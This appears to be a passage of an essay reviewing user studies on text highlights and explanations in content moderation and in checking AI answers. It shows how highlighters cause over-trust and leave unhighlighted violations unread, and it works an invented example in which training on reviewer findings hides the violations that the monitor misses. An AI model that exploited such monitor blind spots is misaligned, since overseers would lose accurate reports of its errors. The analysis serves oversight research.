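The best evidence from professionals is in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with tagged spans, such as "immigrants" for the target and "are parasites" for the dehumanizing comparison. Another third came with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and the rest had no explanation. The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, but the policy rules didn't save them any time.

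Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. But people had made the tags, and only about a tenth of the posts had deliberately wrong ones. Calabrese and colleagues avoided automatic tags because the best available model had an F1 score of only 53 percent.

Unreliable highlights can make people less accurate. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked crowd workers to sort research abstracts and product reviews, and varied how many of the texts had useful highlights. In one test where 83 percent did, the median decision time fell from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, with no change in median accuracy. When only a third of the product reviews had useful highlights, workers were significantly less accurate than with no highlights, and also less accurate than when every highlight was useless. Workers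 may have learned to ignore highlights that never helped but kept paying attention to those that were sometimes right.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, looked at toxicity itself. They had 480 people guess what share of an earlier group had called a comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Some saw a model's prediction, some saw its highlights, and some saw both:

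| What people saw | Right (%) | Too low (%) | Too high (%) | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

Highlights alone didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but they led people to underestimate toxicity more often and overestimate it less often. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. People who saw both the highlights and the model's prediction also questioned the model less when it predicted that a comment was harmless, and such comments usually had no highlights. The model was right only 37.5 percent of the time because the researchers deliberately chose many comments that it got wrong, so a better model would probably mislead people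 less.

Over-trust shows up most clearly in *HoT* (2025), where a language model tagged the key facts in its own answers to mathematics and reading questions. In the study, 63 students judged whether answers were right, with or without these highlights. Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognized more of the right answers (84 percent instead of 79) but fewer of the wrong ones (55 percent instead of 72). If nine answers in ten were right, highlights would raise overall accuracy from 78 to 82 percent, but an overseer trying to catch wrong answers would do worse, accepting 45 percent of them instead of 28.

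These highlights marked supporting facts, which may make an answer look well founded. Highlights on suspected faults could instead make people too suspicious. For instance, people working with CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people working alone.

An explanation may help more than a highlight in subtle cases. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues tested explanations of the prejudice that a statement implied, in an experiment with over 450 people. Expert-written explanations improved people's performance on hard toxic examples by 7.2 percent, and machine-written ones improved it by 2.4 percent.

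Software can also hide the text that a model highlights. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) disguised the targets of hateful comments and paraphrased the offensive words to protect moderators from distress. Moderators took longer, but their accuracy and the share of hateful comments they caught didn't change significantly.

### The violations that nobody reads

Reviewers who read only highlighted replies miss the violations in the rest. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, and 200 of them contain a violation. A highlighter with 70 percent recall marks 140 of the violations, and it also marks something in 490 harmless replies. Even if reviewers recognize every violation in the 630 highlighted replies, they miss the other 60.

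The reviewers save 94 percent of the reading and find 140 of the 200 violations. The other 60 reach users without a reviewer having read them. The reviewers' records would show a violation rate of 1.4 percent instead of 2 percent, and no one could tell from those records that the rate was too low.

Now suppose the developers train the chatbot on what the reviewers found. Training removes 80 percent of the kinds of violation that the highlighter marks and none of the others:

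| | Violations in 10,000 replies | Violations the reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 140 |
| After training | 88 | 28 |

The reviewers would report an 80 percent improvement, although violations fell by only 56 percent. The highlighter's recall would also drop from 70 to 32 percent, even though the highlighter itself had not changed, because the violations it can find would be a smaller share of the total. The remaining violations would tend to be sarcasm, condescension and missing warnings, if the highlighter has the same weaknesses as the detectors tested so far.

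Reviewers can estimate the gap by also reading a random sample of the replies without highlights. Before training, there are 9,370 such replies, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about six violations on average. That is enough for only a rough estimate of the 60 violations, but it would at least show the developers that the gap exists. The sample has to be random because choosing the replies with the lowest overall scores would miss any violation that the reward model doesn't penalize.

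Another approach is to improve the highlighter's recall. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes training a second network to look for signs of a personal attack in the unhighlighted text, so that the highlighter learns to highlight them all. Carton and colleagues used this method to produce the full highlights in their 2020 experiment, but people still underestimated toxicity more often than they did without highlights.

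Reviewers who notice the gaps may instead stop relying on the highlights. Some translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues said they disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights had missed errors. In the invented case, reviewers who did this could find the other 60 violations, but they would have to read all 10,000 replies.
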